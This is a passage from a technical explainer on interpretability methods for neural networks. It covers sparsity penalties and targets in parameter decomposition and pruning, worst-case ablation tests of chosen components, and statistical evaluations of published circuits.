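| Target sparsity | share of components kept | which ones, and the price |

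### A number or a price

Top-k is useful when a model has to fit into a given amount of memory. When the goal is to explain the network, choosing k means guessing how the network works. SPD replaced APD's top-k rule with a weighted penalty, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that the penalty's coefficient needed much less precise tuning than k in their toy networks. They note that if unneeded components had no effect at all on the output, any coefficient slightly above zero would be enough in principle.

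That tolerance depends on a gap between useful and useless components. If removing half the components does no harm and removing each of the others does a harm of 0.5, every λ between 0 and 0.5 selects the same set. If the harms are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, every change in λ changes the set. Language models seem closer to the second case. In 2026 work on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues list the same coefficient among the most sensitive settings.

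Pruning researchers also had trouble controlling sparsity with a penalty. *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (2022) reports that penalizing a weighted count of the remaining parameters could produce models of drastically different sizes when the learning rate or pruning schedule changed. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues trained an image classifier with hard concrete gates and a range of values for the penalty weight λ. More than 80% of the gates stayed active as λ increased by several orders of magnitude, then the share dropped suddenly below 40%.

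Such a jump can happen even with two components. Suppose the loss is 1 with neither component, 0.6 with one and 0 with both. Adding a penalty of λ for each component kept makes the totals 1, 0.6 + λ and 2λ. The total is lowest with both components when λ is below 0.5 and with neither when λ is above 0.5, but it is never lowest with exactly one.

### A target and a Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier is a price that training adjusts until a constraint holds. After each training step, Gallego-Posada and colleagues update theirs by

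λ ← max(0, λ + η · (share of gates active − target share))

where η is a learning rate. The price starts at 0 and rises for as long as the network has too many active gates. By the time the network reaches the target, the price may be so high that removal continues past it. They therefore reset λ to 0 whenever the network meets the target. On ResNet50, a larger image classifier, targets of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% gave active shares of 90.4%, 70.8%, 50.2% and 30.3%.

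*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to attention heads and MLP channels in language models with frozen weights. Each head or channel has one trainable number z, which starts at 1.

1. Multiply the component's output by max(0, z).
2. Turn z into a retention score s, which stands in for the count. The score is 0 at z = 0, rises to 0.5 at z = μ, and is 1 from z = 2μ upwards.
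3. Average the scores to get s̄, and add the same penalty as in Edge Pruning, λ₁(s̄ − ρ) + λ₂(s̄ − ρ)², where ρ is the share of components to keep.
4. Lower μ gradually from 0.5 towards 0.

Lowering μ brings the score closer to a true count. A component with z = 0.1 scores about 0.05 when μ = 0.5, but 1 when μ = 0.05. Another term, proportional to the average of s(1 − s), pushes the scores away from intermediate values.

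If the target ρ is 0.8 and the average score s̄ is 0.9, λ₁ rises in proportion to the excess of 0.1. If the average falls to 0.75, λ₁ falls too. When s̄ equals ρ, the quadratic term has no slope, so λ₁ alone determines how strongly the penalty discourages keeping more components. By then, training has found a value for λ₁ that someone would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

The quadratic term also makes some otherwise unreachable sizes possible. In the two-component example, let the target be one component, and measure the deviation in components. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.2, the objective is 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 with no components kept, 0.6 with one, and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 with both, so keeping one now gives the lowest value.

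Huang and colleagues used the same settings in every experiment and always came within 1% of the target sparsity. When they removed 20% of the components from LLaMA-7B, its average accuracy fell from 66.0% to 64.1%. A version with ordinary hard concrete gates scored 60.0%.

A person who sets a sparsity target still has several choices to make, including whether to apply it to the whole model or to each part separately. DeepSeekMoE-16B divides its MLP layers into "experts" and uses only some of them for each token. Its accuracy was 2 percentage points lower when every expert had to have the same sparsity than with a single global target, which let training prune rarely used experts more heavily.

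The learning rate for the multipliers also matters. *The Heuristic Core* (2024), a study of subnetworks in pretrained language models, raised its sparsity target gradually during training. When the multipliers adapted too slowly, sparsity stayed below 0.001% until the target had reached about 15%. Sparsity then jumped past the target, and the model lost a lot of performance. For a final target of 50%, the gradual increase took up 9,000 of the 9,300 training steps.

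Another option is to train towards one target and choose a different size afterwards. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), which studies language models that process long texts, does this by choosing k after training the masks, but performance is best near the sparsity used in training.

When the goal is to explain a network, a sparsity target has the same weakness as k. This is a reason to keep the weighted penalty, as SPD and VPD do.

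### The power-p penalty

A learned mask with random gates can use the expected number of open gates as its penalty. SPD and VPD instead penalise the predicted causal importances, g, directly. For each token, they add up

Σ gᵖ

over all subcomponents, with p greater than 0, and multiply the average over tokens by a coefficient. The exponent p determines how the penalty treats values between 0 and 1:

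| g | p = 2 | p = 1 | p = 0.4 | Count of non-zero values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As p approaches 0, gᵖ approaches 1 for every g above 0, so the sum approaches the number of subcomponents with g above 0. Ten subcomponents with g = 0.1 add 0.1 to the sum at p = 2 and about 4.0 at p = 0.4, while one subcomponent with g = 1 adds 1 in both cases. A small p therefore makes training less likely to leave many subcomponents slightly important.

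A small p makes it hard to recover a subcomponent that the predictor wrongly rates near 0 early in training, because the penalty's slope, p · gᵖ⁻¹, is steep there. At p = 0.4, the slope rises from 0.4 at g = 1 to about 1.6 at g = 0.1 and about 6.3 at g = 0.01, and it keeps growing without limit as g approaches 0. At p = 2, the slope is 2g, which falls to 0 as g does.

A simple model shows both effects. Suppose a subcomponent with rating g adds a reconstruction loss of h(1 − g)² and a penalty of 0.1 · gᵖ, where h is the reconstruction loss from rating a needed subcomponent at 0. If the penalty were instead a fixed 0.1 for each subcomponent with a nonzero rating, training should remove a subcomponent with h = 0.05 and keep one with h = 0.3.

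| Harm h | Where g settles at p = 2 | Where g settles at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.93, or 0 if it starts below about 0.011 |

At p = 2, g reaches the same value wherever it starts, but that value doesn't clearly show whether either subcomponent can be removed. At p = 0.4, the decisions about what to remove are nearly the same as with the count, but g can get stuck at 0 for a needed subcomponent.

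VPD combines the two by lowering p linearly from 2.0 to 0.4 over training, a procedure called p-annealing. In the main run of 400,000 steps, p stayed above 1 for the first 250,000. This lets training correct early mistakes before the lower p forces a choice. SPD kept p fixed at 1 for some of its toy networks and at 2 for the others.

### Why p above 1 does not reward splitting

Sparse dictionary learning describes activations as sums of a few learned features and penalises the size of each feature's activation, raised to the power p. If p is above 1, training can lower the penalty by splitting a feature into identical copies. At p = 2, one feature with activation 1 has a penalty of 1, while two identical features with activation 0.5 each produce the same sum with a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. More copies lower the penalty further, so these methods keep p at 1 or below.

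In SPD, g measures how necessary a subcomponent is, not how much it contributes. If training splits one important subcomponent into two halves, ablating either loses half the contribution, so both are still necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect both halves to have a g of about 1, which raises the penalty from about 1 to about 2 for any p. This assumes the penalty is weak enough for necessary subcomponents to keep a g near 1.

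### The frequency penalty

The power-p penalty does not prevent the opposite problem, in which one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs. Two rank-one matrices that share a vector add up to another rank-one matrix: uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. If the jobs never occur on the same token, the merged subcomponent is important whenever either of the separate ones would be, so merging them leaves the power-p penalty unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent would do one job when its v·a was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

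VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. For each subcomponent, let s be the sum of gᵖ over all tokens in a batch. The frequency penalty is

s · log₂(1 + s)

summed over subcomponents and divided by the number of tokens. If every g is 0 or 1, s is just the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. Before the division, the costs are:

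| | Power-p penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent needed on 64 tokens | 64 | 64 · log₂ 65 ≈ 385 |
| Two subcomponents needed on 32 tokens each | 64 | 2 · 32 · log₂ 33 ≈ 323 |

Separating the two jobs lowers the frequency penalty by about 16%. Splitting a subcomponent that does only one job doesn't help, because both halves would still be needed on all 64 tokens, for a penalty of about 771.

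The logarithm has a justification in information theory. A small error in a subcomponent's numbers does damage every time the network uses that subcomponent, so subcomponents used often must be stored more precisely. The number of extra bits needed grows with the logarithm of how often the subcomponent is used. But Bushnaq and colleagues chose the formula largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best one.

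The penalty also depends on the batch size. Doubling the batch doubles s for a typical subcomponent, which adds about 1 to the logarithm. VPD gives the frequency penalty half the weight of the power-p penalty, so doubling the batch has about the same effect as increasing the power-p penalty by 50%. Someone who changes the batch size may have to adjust both coefficients.

### Too weak and too strong

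SPD's toy model of compressed computation shows the effect of a badly chosen coefficient. The network receives 100 input features, few of which are active at once, and should output x + ReLU(x) for each feature x. It has only 50 neurons, so the features have to share them. One weight matrix leads into the neurons and another leads out.

With a suitable coefficient, Bushnaq and colleagues found 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, one for each feature. They found 50 in the output matrix, and nearly all of these were important for every feature. They concluded that the 50 form one large component that carries the neurons' results back out.

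Switching on one feature at a time showed how the penalty affected the importance values. When the penalty was too weak, a single feature made many subcomponents of the input matrix important, although one would have been enough. If the penalty was too strong, the importance of needed subcomponents fell far below 1 and the reconstruction loss rose. The output matrix also split into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per feature, and many of them were slightly important for other features too.

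APD had also divided the output matrix into about 100 components, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of k. A badly chosen k and a badly chosen sparsity penalty can thus lead to similar wrong descriptions of the same network, so agreement between two methods doesn't show that either was set correctly.

### The error behind the splitting

The 2025 paper attributed the splitting of the output matrix to too strong a penalty. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of the splitting to SPD's slightly negative masks. The rationale for allowing these masks was that if a subcomponent has no effect on the output, scaling it below zero should have no effect either.

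A negative mask reverses a subcomponent's contribution instead of removing it. If the predictor's raw output is −10, SPD's slope of 0.01 gives a g of −0.1, and the random mask can then take any value between −0.1 and 1. The sparsity penalty used a separate version of g that stopped at 0, so making g more negative did not increase the penalty. During training, these reversed contributions could offset others, which is one plausible reason surplus subcomponents remain.

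Keeping masks from going below 0 largely removed the splitting, but Bushnaq and colleagues still warn that too high a penalty coefficient makes decompositions collapse and reconstruct poorly. Huang and colleagues also ruled out negative masks in their pruning method, to avoid reversed signs and unwanted cancellation.

### Tuning the coefficients

For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend fixing the reconstruction losses first and adjusting the other terms relative to them:

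| Term in the loss | Coefficient in the main run | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with random masks | 0.5 | keep fixed |
| Reconstruction with worst-case masks | 0.5 | keep fixed |
| Power-p penalty | 0.0002 | very sensitive; tune for each model |
| Frequency penalty | 0.0001 | start at half the power-p coefficient |
| Difference between the weights and the sum of subcomponents | 10,000,000 | not very sensitive; raise in factors of 10 |

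They advise tuning the coefficient of the power-p penalty and leaving the schedule for p as it is. If this coefficient is too low, too many subcomponents are important at once. A frequency coefficient that is too low tends to give fewer subcomponents that each do several unrelated jobs. Raising the frequency coefficient also increases the overall pressure to remove subcomponents, so the power-p coefficient may need to be lowered. The learning rates for the main training and for the worst-case masks usually need a lot of tuning as well.

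The total loss is a poor guide for setting the sparsity penalty. At the end of the main run it was 24.6, of which about 24 came from the difference between the weights and the sum of subcomponents, about 0.4 from the two reconstruction losses, and about 0.2 from the two sparsity terms.

Bushnaq and colleagues recommend watching two quantities. The more important is the reconstruction loss under worst-case masks. The other is the average number of subcomponents with g above 0 on a token, which should be much smaller than the rank of the original matrices. In the main run, this average was 205, or fewer than 9 per matrix, while each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. The average number starts high and falls as p falls, so early in training the value of the power-p penalty is a better predictor of its final value.

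The 2025 paper suggests three further checks. At least some importance values should be 1 on most inputs; otherwise, the penalty is probably too strong. Researchers can also insert a mechanism they understand, such as an identity matrix, which passes activations through unchanged, and see whether the decomposition recovers it as a single component. Finally, they can estimate how much noise inactive mechanisms would normally add to the output and require the reconstruction loss to be no larger than that noise could explain.

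Two cut-offs must be set after training. The first separates the subcomponents that the decomposition uses from spare ones. Bushnaq and colleagues advise averaging each subcomponent's importance over a batch and plotting the averages on a logarithmic scale, where there is typically a sharp break between the two groups. Counting the tokens on which a subcomponent has any importance works less well, because many tiny values are meaningless. The plot also helps in choosing how many subcomponents to provide. There should be more than the decomposition uses, but no more than about twice as many.

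The second cut-off determines which subcomponents count as important on a given token. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 hardly changes the predictions. With either value, they are about as good as the original model's were after 11% to 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues used 0 to measure sparsity and 0.1 to collect example texts for labelling what each subcomponent does.

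## Testing the chosen set with random and worst-case ablations

The usual way to check a criterion's choice of components is to remove all the rejected ones at once and compare the network's output with the original. This is the right test for pruning, because the pruned network will always run without those components. An explanation has to meet a higher standard, because removing half of an unimportant component, or removing it while other rejected components stay in place, should also be harmless.

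### Three tests

| Test | Masks on the rejected components | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Joint removal | all 0 | the retained components can produce the output by themselves |
| Random ablation | each drawn at random between 0 and 1 | typical mixtures of rejected components leave the output alone |
| Worst-case ablation | chosen by an optimiser to do the most damage | the optimiser found no mixture that changes the output much |

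In SPD and VPD, the mask on a component of intermediate importance also varies, between its importance g and 1.

Worst-case ablation is the strictest test because the optimiser can choose joint removal or any of the random draws. Random ablation usually catches more than joint removal does, but a set can pass it and still fail joint removal. If there are 10,000 rejected components, their random masks add up to about 5,000, typically within 29 either way. Nearly every draw therefore leaves the rejected components about half on overall, so random ablation almost never tests a network with nearly all of them off.

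Bushnaq and colleagues trained two VPD decompositions that differed only in whether training included worst-case ablations. Worst-case training lowered the cross-entropy most when the masks on unimportant components were close to 0.

### A lookup table that passes joint removal

To show why joint removal is not enough, Bushnaq and colleagues use a more extreme form of the counterexample to Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, with a specialist for every single input. For every input x in the dataset, invent a component θₓ that gives the right output on x by itself:

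f(x | θₓ) = f(x | θ)

where θ stands for the network's actual weights. Each θₓ counts as important only on x, and one last component, important nowhere, again makes up the difference from θ.

Joint removal then reproduces every output exactly, but the result is a lookup table of the dataset. Building it requires only the network's outputs, so it contains no information about how the network computes them.

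A network with a single weight shows how the other tests expose the lookup table. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2 and the dataset has three inputs. The lookup table then has three components equal to 2, one for each input, and a last component equal to 2 − 6 = −4. If the first input is 1, the output should be 2. Only the first component counts as important for this input, and the masks on the other three can take any value.

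| Masks on the components 2, 2 and −4 | Output |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (joint removal) | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 (the original network) | 2 |
| random | 2 on average, but typically off by about 1.4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −2 |

The network gives the correct output when all the supposedly unimportant components are removed and when none are. The decomposition fails only when some are removed and others are kept.

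New inputs would also expose a literal lookup table, because it has no component for them. They would be less useful for detecting components that each specialize in a whole kind of input, since one of those components would already handle a new input of a familiar kind.

Bushnaq and colleagues care about these in-between cases because they want to combine explanations. Suppose the components in set S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. If the components in S₂ that aren't needed for x₁ are truly unimportant there, the network should still give the right output on both inputs with both sets switched on. Researchers could then merge explanations of single prompts into an account of a whole task, and eventually of the whole network. In the lookup table, combining the first two inputs' components gives a weight of 4 instead of 2, so the explanations can't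 be merged.

### How an optimiser finds a damaging ablation

Gradients show which small changes to the masks would do more harm. VPD uses them in projected gradient ascent, which works as follows.

1. Give every component a number r between 0 and 1, which sets its mask at g + (1 − g)r.
2. Run the masked network and measure the reconstruction loss.
3. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every r.
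4. Move each r in the direction that increases the loss.
5. Move any r that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose both cancelling components in y = x + 3x − 3x have an importance of 0, so their masks m₁ and m₂ are free, and let x = 1. The squared error is 9(m₁ − m₂)². Starting from masks of 0.6 and 0.5, the error is 0.09. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the masks to 0.78 and 0.32, and the error rises to 1.90. The second step would move them to 1.61 and −0.51, so the projection sets them to 1 and 0. The error is then 9, the largest possible, compared with an average of 1.5 for random masks.

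The search can also miss a damaging setting. If both masks start at 0.5, the slope is 0, so they never move. Every worst-case figure is therefore a lower bound on the real worst case. A high loss proves that the rejected components can change the output, but they may still be able to when the loss is low, because a different optimiser or more steps might find a way.

### Training against worst-case ablations

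SPD trained with random masks alone, which can miss rare but very harmful combinations. VPD therefore adds the loss under worst-case masks to its training objective. Searching for these masks from scratch at every training step would take a lot of compute, so VPD keeps one set of r values throughout training and updates it three times per step. Each position in each text of the batch has its own values, but the texts change at every step. Values that raise the loss on only one text soon lose their effect, so the search favours values that raise it on many.

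The subcomponents never add up exactly to the original matrix. VPD treats the difference as one more component with an importance of 0, so the optimiser can remove it too. If that difference contained something the network needs, the optimiser could raise the loss by removing it.

Random masks still supply half of VPD's reconstruction loss. They mainly keep training from stalling at the start, but they also stop it from improving the worst case while making the average worse. VPD avoids SPD's extra run for every matrix by masking a random number of randomly chosen matrices in a single run.

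If the masks are reused, training might adapt the decomposition to them and leave them stuck at a setting that does little harm, with no small change that would do more. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate the decomposition using new masks for each batch and more optimisation steps. At the end of the main run, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.24 with random masks, 0.57 with the reused masks and 0.93 with new ones. Part of the gap between the last two figures may come from other differences in set-up, because the training loss masks only some of the matrices at each step.

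### "The princess lost her crown"

The clearest example of what the milder tests miss is a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the 67-million-parameter language model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction. They froze the decomposition and fitted new importance values for this prompt, with a sparsity penalty and a cross-entropy loss on "her". They did this in three ways, using different masks during fitting, then tested each set with four steps of worst-case optimisation.

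| Masks used to choose the set | Subcomponents kept | "her", importances as masks | "her", random masks | "her", worst-case masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances used directly | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and worst-case | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The set of six looks like a good explanation. Four of its subcomponents carry information from "princess" to "lost" through the first MLP layer and the last attention layer, namely that the subject is female. The other two, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely. The same six, at the same positions, also predict "her" for "The lady lost", again with a probability of 0.895. Random masks reduce that probability to 0.275.

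These pathways are not artifacts of the fitting. The subcomponents that contribute most to "her" in the set of 150 are almost exactly the ones in these pathways. Removing the last subcomponent of the first pathway from the intact model changes its top prediction to "his".

The problem comes from the subcomponents that the small set leaves out. The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, which results from many computations, some of which favour other words. Running only the six subcomponents removes most of the computations that favour other words, so the probability of "her" rises. An optimiser can reduce that probability to almost nothing by switching some of these computations back on without the ones that normally counteract them. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but the rest also matter.

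Random masks did not reveal this. They raised the probability to 0.969, and even the set chosen with random masks failed under worst-case masks. This is a direct reason not to rely on SPD's original test for single-prompt explanations.

The set of 150 is also incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues take the fall to 0.443 as a sign that it still misses some of the relevant computation. It gives "her" a probability of 1.000, far above the original model's 0.586, because the cross-entropy loss rewards any increase in that probability.

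Comparing the sizes of the two sets requires care because the sparsity penalty also differed. Its weight was 1.0 for the set of six and 0.09 for the set of 150, about eleven times less. Some of the difference in size must be due to the penalty, but the experiment can't show how much.

The near-identical prompt "The prince lost" gave similar results. The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The set chosen with worst-case masks had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the princess set of 150, at the same positions. With this set, the probability of "his" was 1.000 using the importances as masks and 0.383 using worst-case masks. Choosing a set using the importances directly again gave a set of six that was not robust. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with the prince's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns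 unless something contradicts them.

### Closing a bracket

The bracket prompt, "< u , v", allows a fairer comparison of set sizes. The intact model predicts the closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. With the importances serving as masks and a penalty weight of 0.1, 14 subcomponents were enough for this prediction. With worst-case masks and a weight of 0.05, the chosen set had 158. Bushnaq and colleagues also fitted a set for the same bracket one step earlier, directly after "u", where its probability is 0.119. Using worst-case masks and a weight of 0.1, they got 162 subcomponents. The choice of masks seems to account for most of the difference between 14 and 162, since the penalty weights were equal and the two predictions are closely related.

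The bracket experiment also includes a check that doesn't depend on an optimiser. The set of 158 contains five subcomponents that write the output of the second attention layer at "v". Removing them from the intact model lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model clearly needs them. Removing the same five from the set of 158 gave different answers under different masks:

| Network with the five subcomponents removed | Probability of the closing bracket |
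|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.015 |
| Set of 158, importances as masks | about 1.000 |
| Set of 158, worst-case masks | 0.021 |

Someone who used the importances as masks would wrongly conclude that this attention layer can be removed. The worst-case masks are consistent with an ordinary ablation of the original network, which supports worst-case testing here but doesn't prove that it is always right.

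Removing the third attention layer's output subcomponents at "v" from the intact model also cuts the bracket's probability, to 0.02, and raises the probability of a round closing bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicts that some bracket will close, but no longer predicts the correct kind.

### How robust the whole decomposition is

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the whole model's cross-entropy on ordinary text under several kinds of mask. They also expressed each result as the share of the original training the model had needed to perform equally well. All the masked runs in the table leave out the difference between the model's weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

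| Masks | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0, fully on | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5, fully on | 3.02 | 8% |

The share of training falls steeply because the last stages of training improve a model only slightly. With every subcomponent kept, the cross-entropy rises by 0.01, which corresponds to losing the last 18% of training.

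Random masks do less harm here than removing all the unimportant subcomponents together, though one might expect the opposite. Unimportant subcomponents still contribute a little, and random masks leave them about half on, so roughly half of that contribution remains. A good score with random masks alone would therefore overstate how complete the retained subcomponents are.

The worst-case results depend strongly on how long the optimiser runs. Bushnaq and colleagues tested 128 texts of 512 tokens, with the same r values for every text:

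| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 20 steps, the masked model is noticeably worse than the original, but its text is not complete nonsense. After 160 steps, it is much worse than uniform guessing because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens, even though the optimiser has changed only the subcomponents that the predictor rates as wholly or partly unimportant.

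Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more. They think much higher robustness is achievable, and they call their optimiser relatively primitive. One improvement they suggest is to concentrate the search on combinations of subcomponents that are important for other inputs in the same batch. Those are also the combinations that matter when researchers merge explanations.

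### Why complete robustness may be too much to ask

A correct decomposition could still fail a worst-case test. Many theoretical models of neural networks contain more circuits than neurons, with only a few circuits in use on any one input. The circuits share neurons, so the unused ones add a little noise to the output. This noise is normally harmless because the circuits' contributions are unrelated and mostly cancel.

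Suppose 10,000 unused components each shift the output by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. With all of them on, or all of them off, the total shift is 0. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.03, which is the variation in each component's contribution, about 0.0003, multiplied by the square root of 10,000. An optimiser can instead keep the 5,000 upward shifts and remove the 5,000 downward ones. The total shift is then 5, more than 170 times the random result, even though the network isn't using these components in any ordinary sense.

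Requiring complete robustness would force training to label most of these components important. This would cause false retention on a large scale and make the explanation of each input almost as long as a description of the whole network.

Bushnaq and colleagues fix this by making the optimiser use the same r values for many inputs. If the noise directions are unrelated between inputs, values that suit one input will not suit the others. In the example, masks tuned to one input still shift its output by 5, but shift the output on any other input by only about 0.07. Requiring the same masks for 128 inputs reduces the average squared error from 25 to about 0.2.

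A systematic mistake doesn't average out in this way. If a decomposition labels both halves of the cancelling pair unimportant, keeping one half and removing the other changes the output on every input where x isn't 0. Shared masks therefore distinguish faults that recur across the data from coincidences on a single input, at least when the noise behaves as it does in this example.

The remedy doesn't specify how many inputs should share the masks or how many steps the optimiser should take. Sharing across the entire dataset would be ideal, but it takes too much compute during training. The number of steps matters even more, since the same decomposition goes from usable at 20 steps to useless at 160. This collapse is more likely to come from faults in the decomposition that affect many texts than from noise tuned to a few. The r values were the same for all 128 texts, and for one text alone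 to produce the average divergence of 40.2, its own divergence would have to exceed 5,000.

Experiments on a single prompt can't share masks. For the princess and bracket prompts, Bushnaq and colleagues limited the optimiser to the subcomponents that VPD's predictor had given an importance above 0 on that prompt, and gave the rest random masks. This stops the optimiser from exploiting most of the noise, but the test then can't fully expose a subcomponent that the predictor wrongly rated 0. An unrestricted optimiser might have pushed the probability of "her" below 0.443, but nobody could then have told how much of the fall was due to noise.

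The test may also be too strict because several rank-one subcomponents can belong to one larger mechanism, and the optimiser may remove some of them while keeping the rest. A single mask for the whole mechanism would prevent this, but VPD groups subcomponents into larger components only after training. Training therefore requires robustness even to ablations that separate parts of the same mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

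They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, but suggest basing it on how the decomposition will be used. An engineer who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the components that matter for biology texts and would need the model to behave normally on everything else. That ablation is very unlikely to match one that harms the model's behavior on some unrelated input, and if it did, only that input would be affected. A decomposition would then be robust enough if no ablation that people actually perform is likely to be harmful.

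This is a sensible standard for editing, where people can list and test their intended changes. It is harder to apply to the larger aim of merging explanations across a whole network, because nobody knows in advance which combinations that will involve. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is their main uncertainty about whether the current decomposition is robust enough. They also concede that unused circuits are slightly involved in the output, so a short description that omits them is only mostly faithful.

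### Would earlier circuits pass?

Based on the pronoun and bracket experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers choose components by masking without an adversary, which they say covers a large fraction of the work on finding circuits. They consider it "very unlikely" that the masks learned in earlier studies are robust. Those studies used the learned masks themselves as the ablation, so training did not require partly removing a rejected component to be as harmless as fully removing it.

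The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments tested subcomponents of VPD's own decomposition on three short prompts, not published circuits. A set fitted to one prompt only has to produce one correct prediction, so it is easy to find a small set that succeeds for the wrong reasons. Published circuits usually have to work on hundreds or thousands of prompts. They also consist of attention heads, neurons or connections, and researchers replace the activations of the rejected parts instead of removing weights.

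Statistical tests of published circuits lend the claim some support. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six of them. Two belong to small networks compiled from known programs, and researchers found the other four by hand in trained transformers. One of these four repeats a sequence seen earlier in the text (induction), and another completes Python documentation (docstring). The remaining two are the GPT-2 small circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than. The three strictest tests were:

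- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either side of 50%.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then cut one of the new connections.

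| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled networks | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled networks passed every test, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. None of the four circuits found by hand passed the equivalence test, even though it used ordinary ablation. If joint removal changes the output, the circuit can't be safe under worst-case ablation, because joint removal is one of the options the optimiser could select.

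A circuit can fail the equivalence test without being badly wrong. The test counts how often the circuit does better or worse than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt fails completely. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits did much better against random alternatives, matching the model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Even a random circuit that large can lack a few connections the task depends on. But Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on how well each matched the model.

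Measuring how much performance drops when the circuit is removed turned out to be a poor test by itself. On IOI and Greater-Than, replacing activations with ones from altered prompts did less harm when applied to the whole model than when applied to the circuit alone. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) keeps the ablation fixed, replacing activations outside the circuit with resampled ones, and searches for the prompts on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's, measured by KL divergence. The IOI circuit failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on a significant fraction of prompts, and the circuits did especially badly on particular kinds of IOI and docstring prompts. The paper suggests building a worst-case measure like this into automatic circuit searches to make the resulting circuits more robust.

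Searching for the worst prompt and searching for the worst mask reveal different faults. The lookup table reproduces the output on every input in its dataset, so a search for the worst input there would find no error, while a search over masks would quickly expose the problem. Conversely, a circuit might reproduce the output under every partial ablation on common prompts but fail on a rare kind of prompt missing from the dataset.

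Circuits in weight-sparse transformers also did poorly in the OpenAI team's early trials of a stricter test than mean ablation. But neither that team nor Shi and colleagues ran VPD's test, so the claim that most published circuits would fail it is a well-founded but untested prediction.

A circuit that fails a worst-case ablation can still be sufficient to produce the behaviour when everything else carries replacement values, as the six subcomponents are for "her". The failure contradicts the circuit's discoverers only if they made the stronger claim that the rest of the network plays no part. VPD's own decomposition also fails that stronger standard once the optimiser has 160 steps, so a fair comparison would have to give published circuits and VPD the same number of steps and the same amount of sharing between inputs.

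## How learned and hand-set criteria compare on the same problems

To compare two criteria fairly, researchers must apply both to the same network, remove the same share of it, and allow each the same computation and tuning. At least one of these usually differs, and sometimes that difference determines which criterion does better.

### Magnitude against learned gates

Gale, Elsen and Hooker compared magnitude pruning with two learned criteria in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The learned criteria were the hard concrete gate of Louizos and colleagues and variational dropout, which learns how much random noise each weight tolerates and removes the weights that tolerate the most. They tested all three methods on an English-to-German translation transformer and on ResNet-50, an image classifier, removing 50% to 98% of the weights. Every method pruned the weights during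 training and used the same number of training steps. The study ran more than 4,000 experiments, including tuning.

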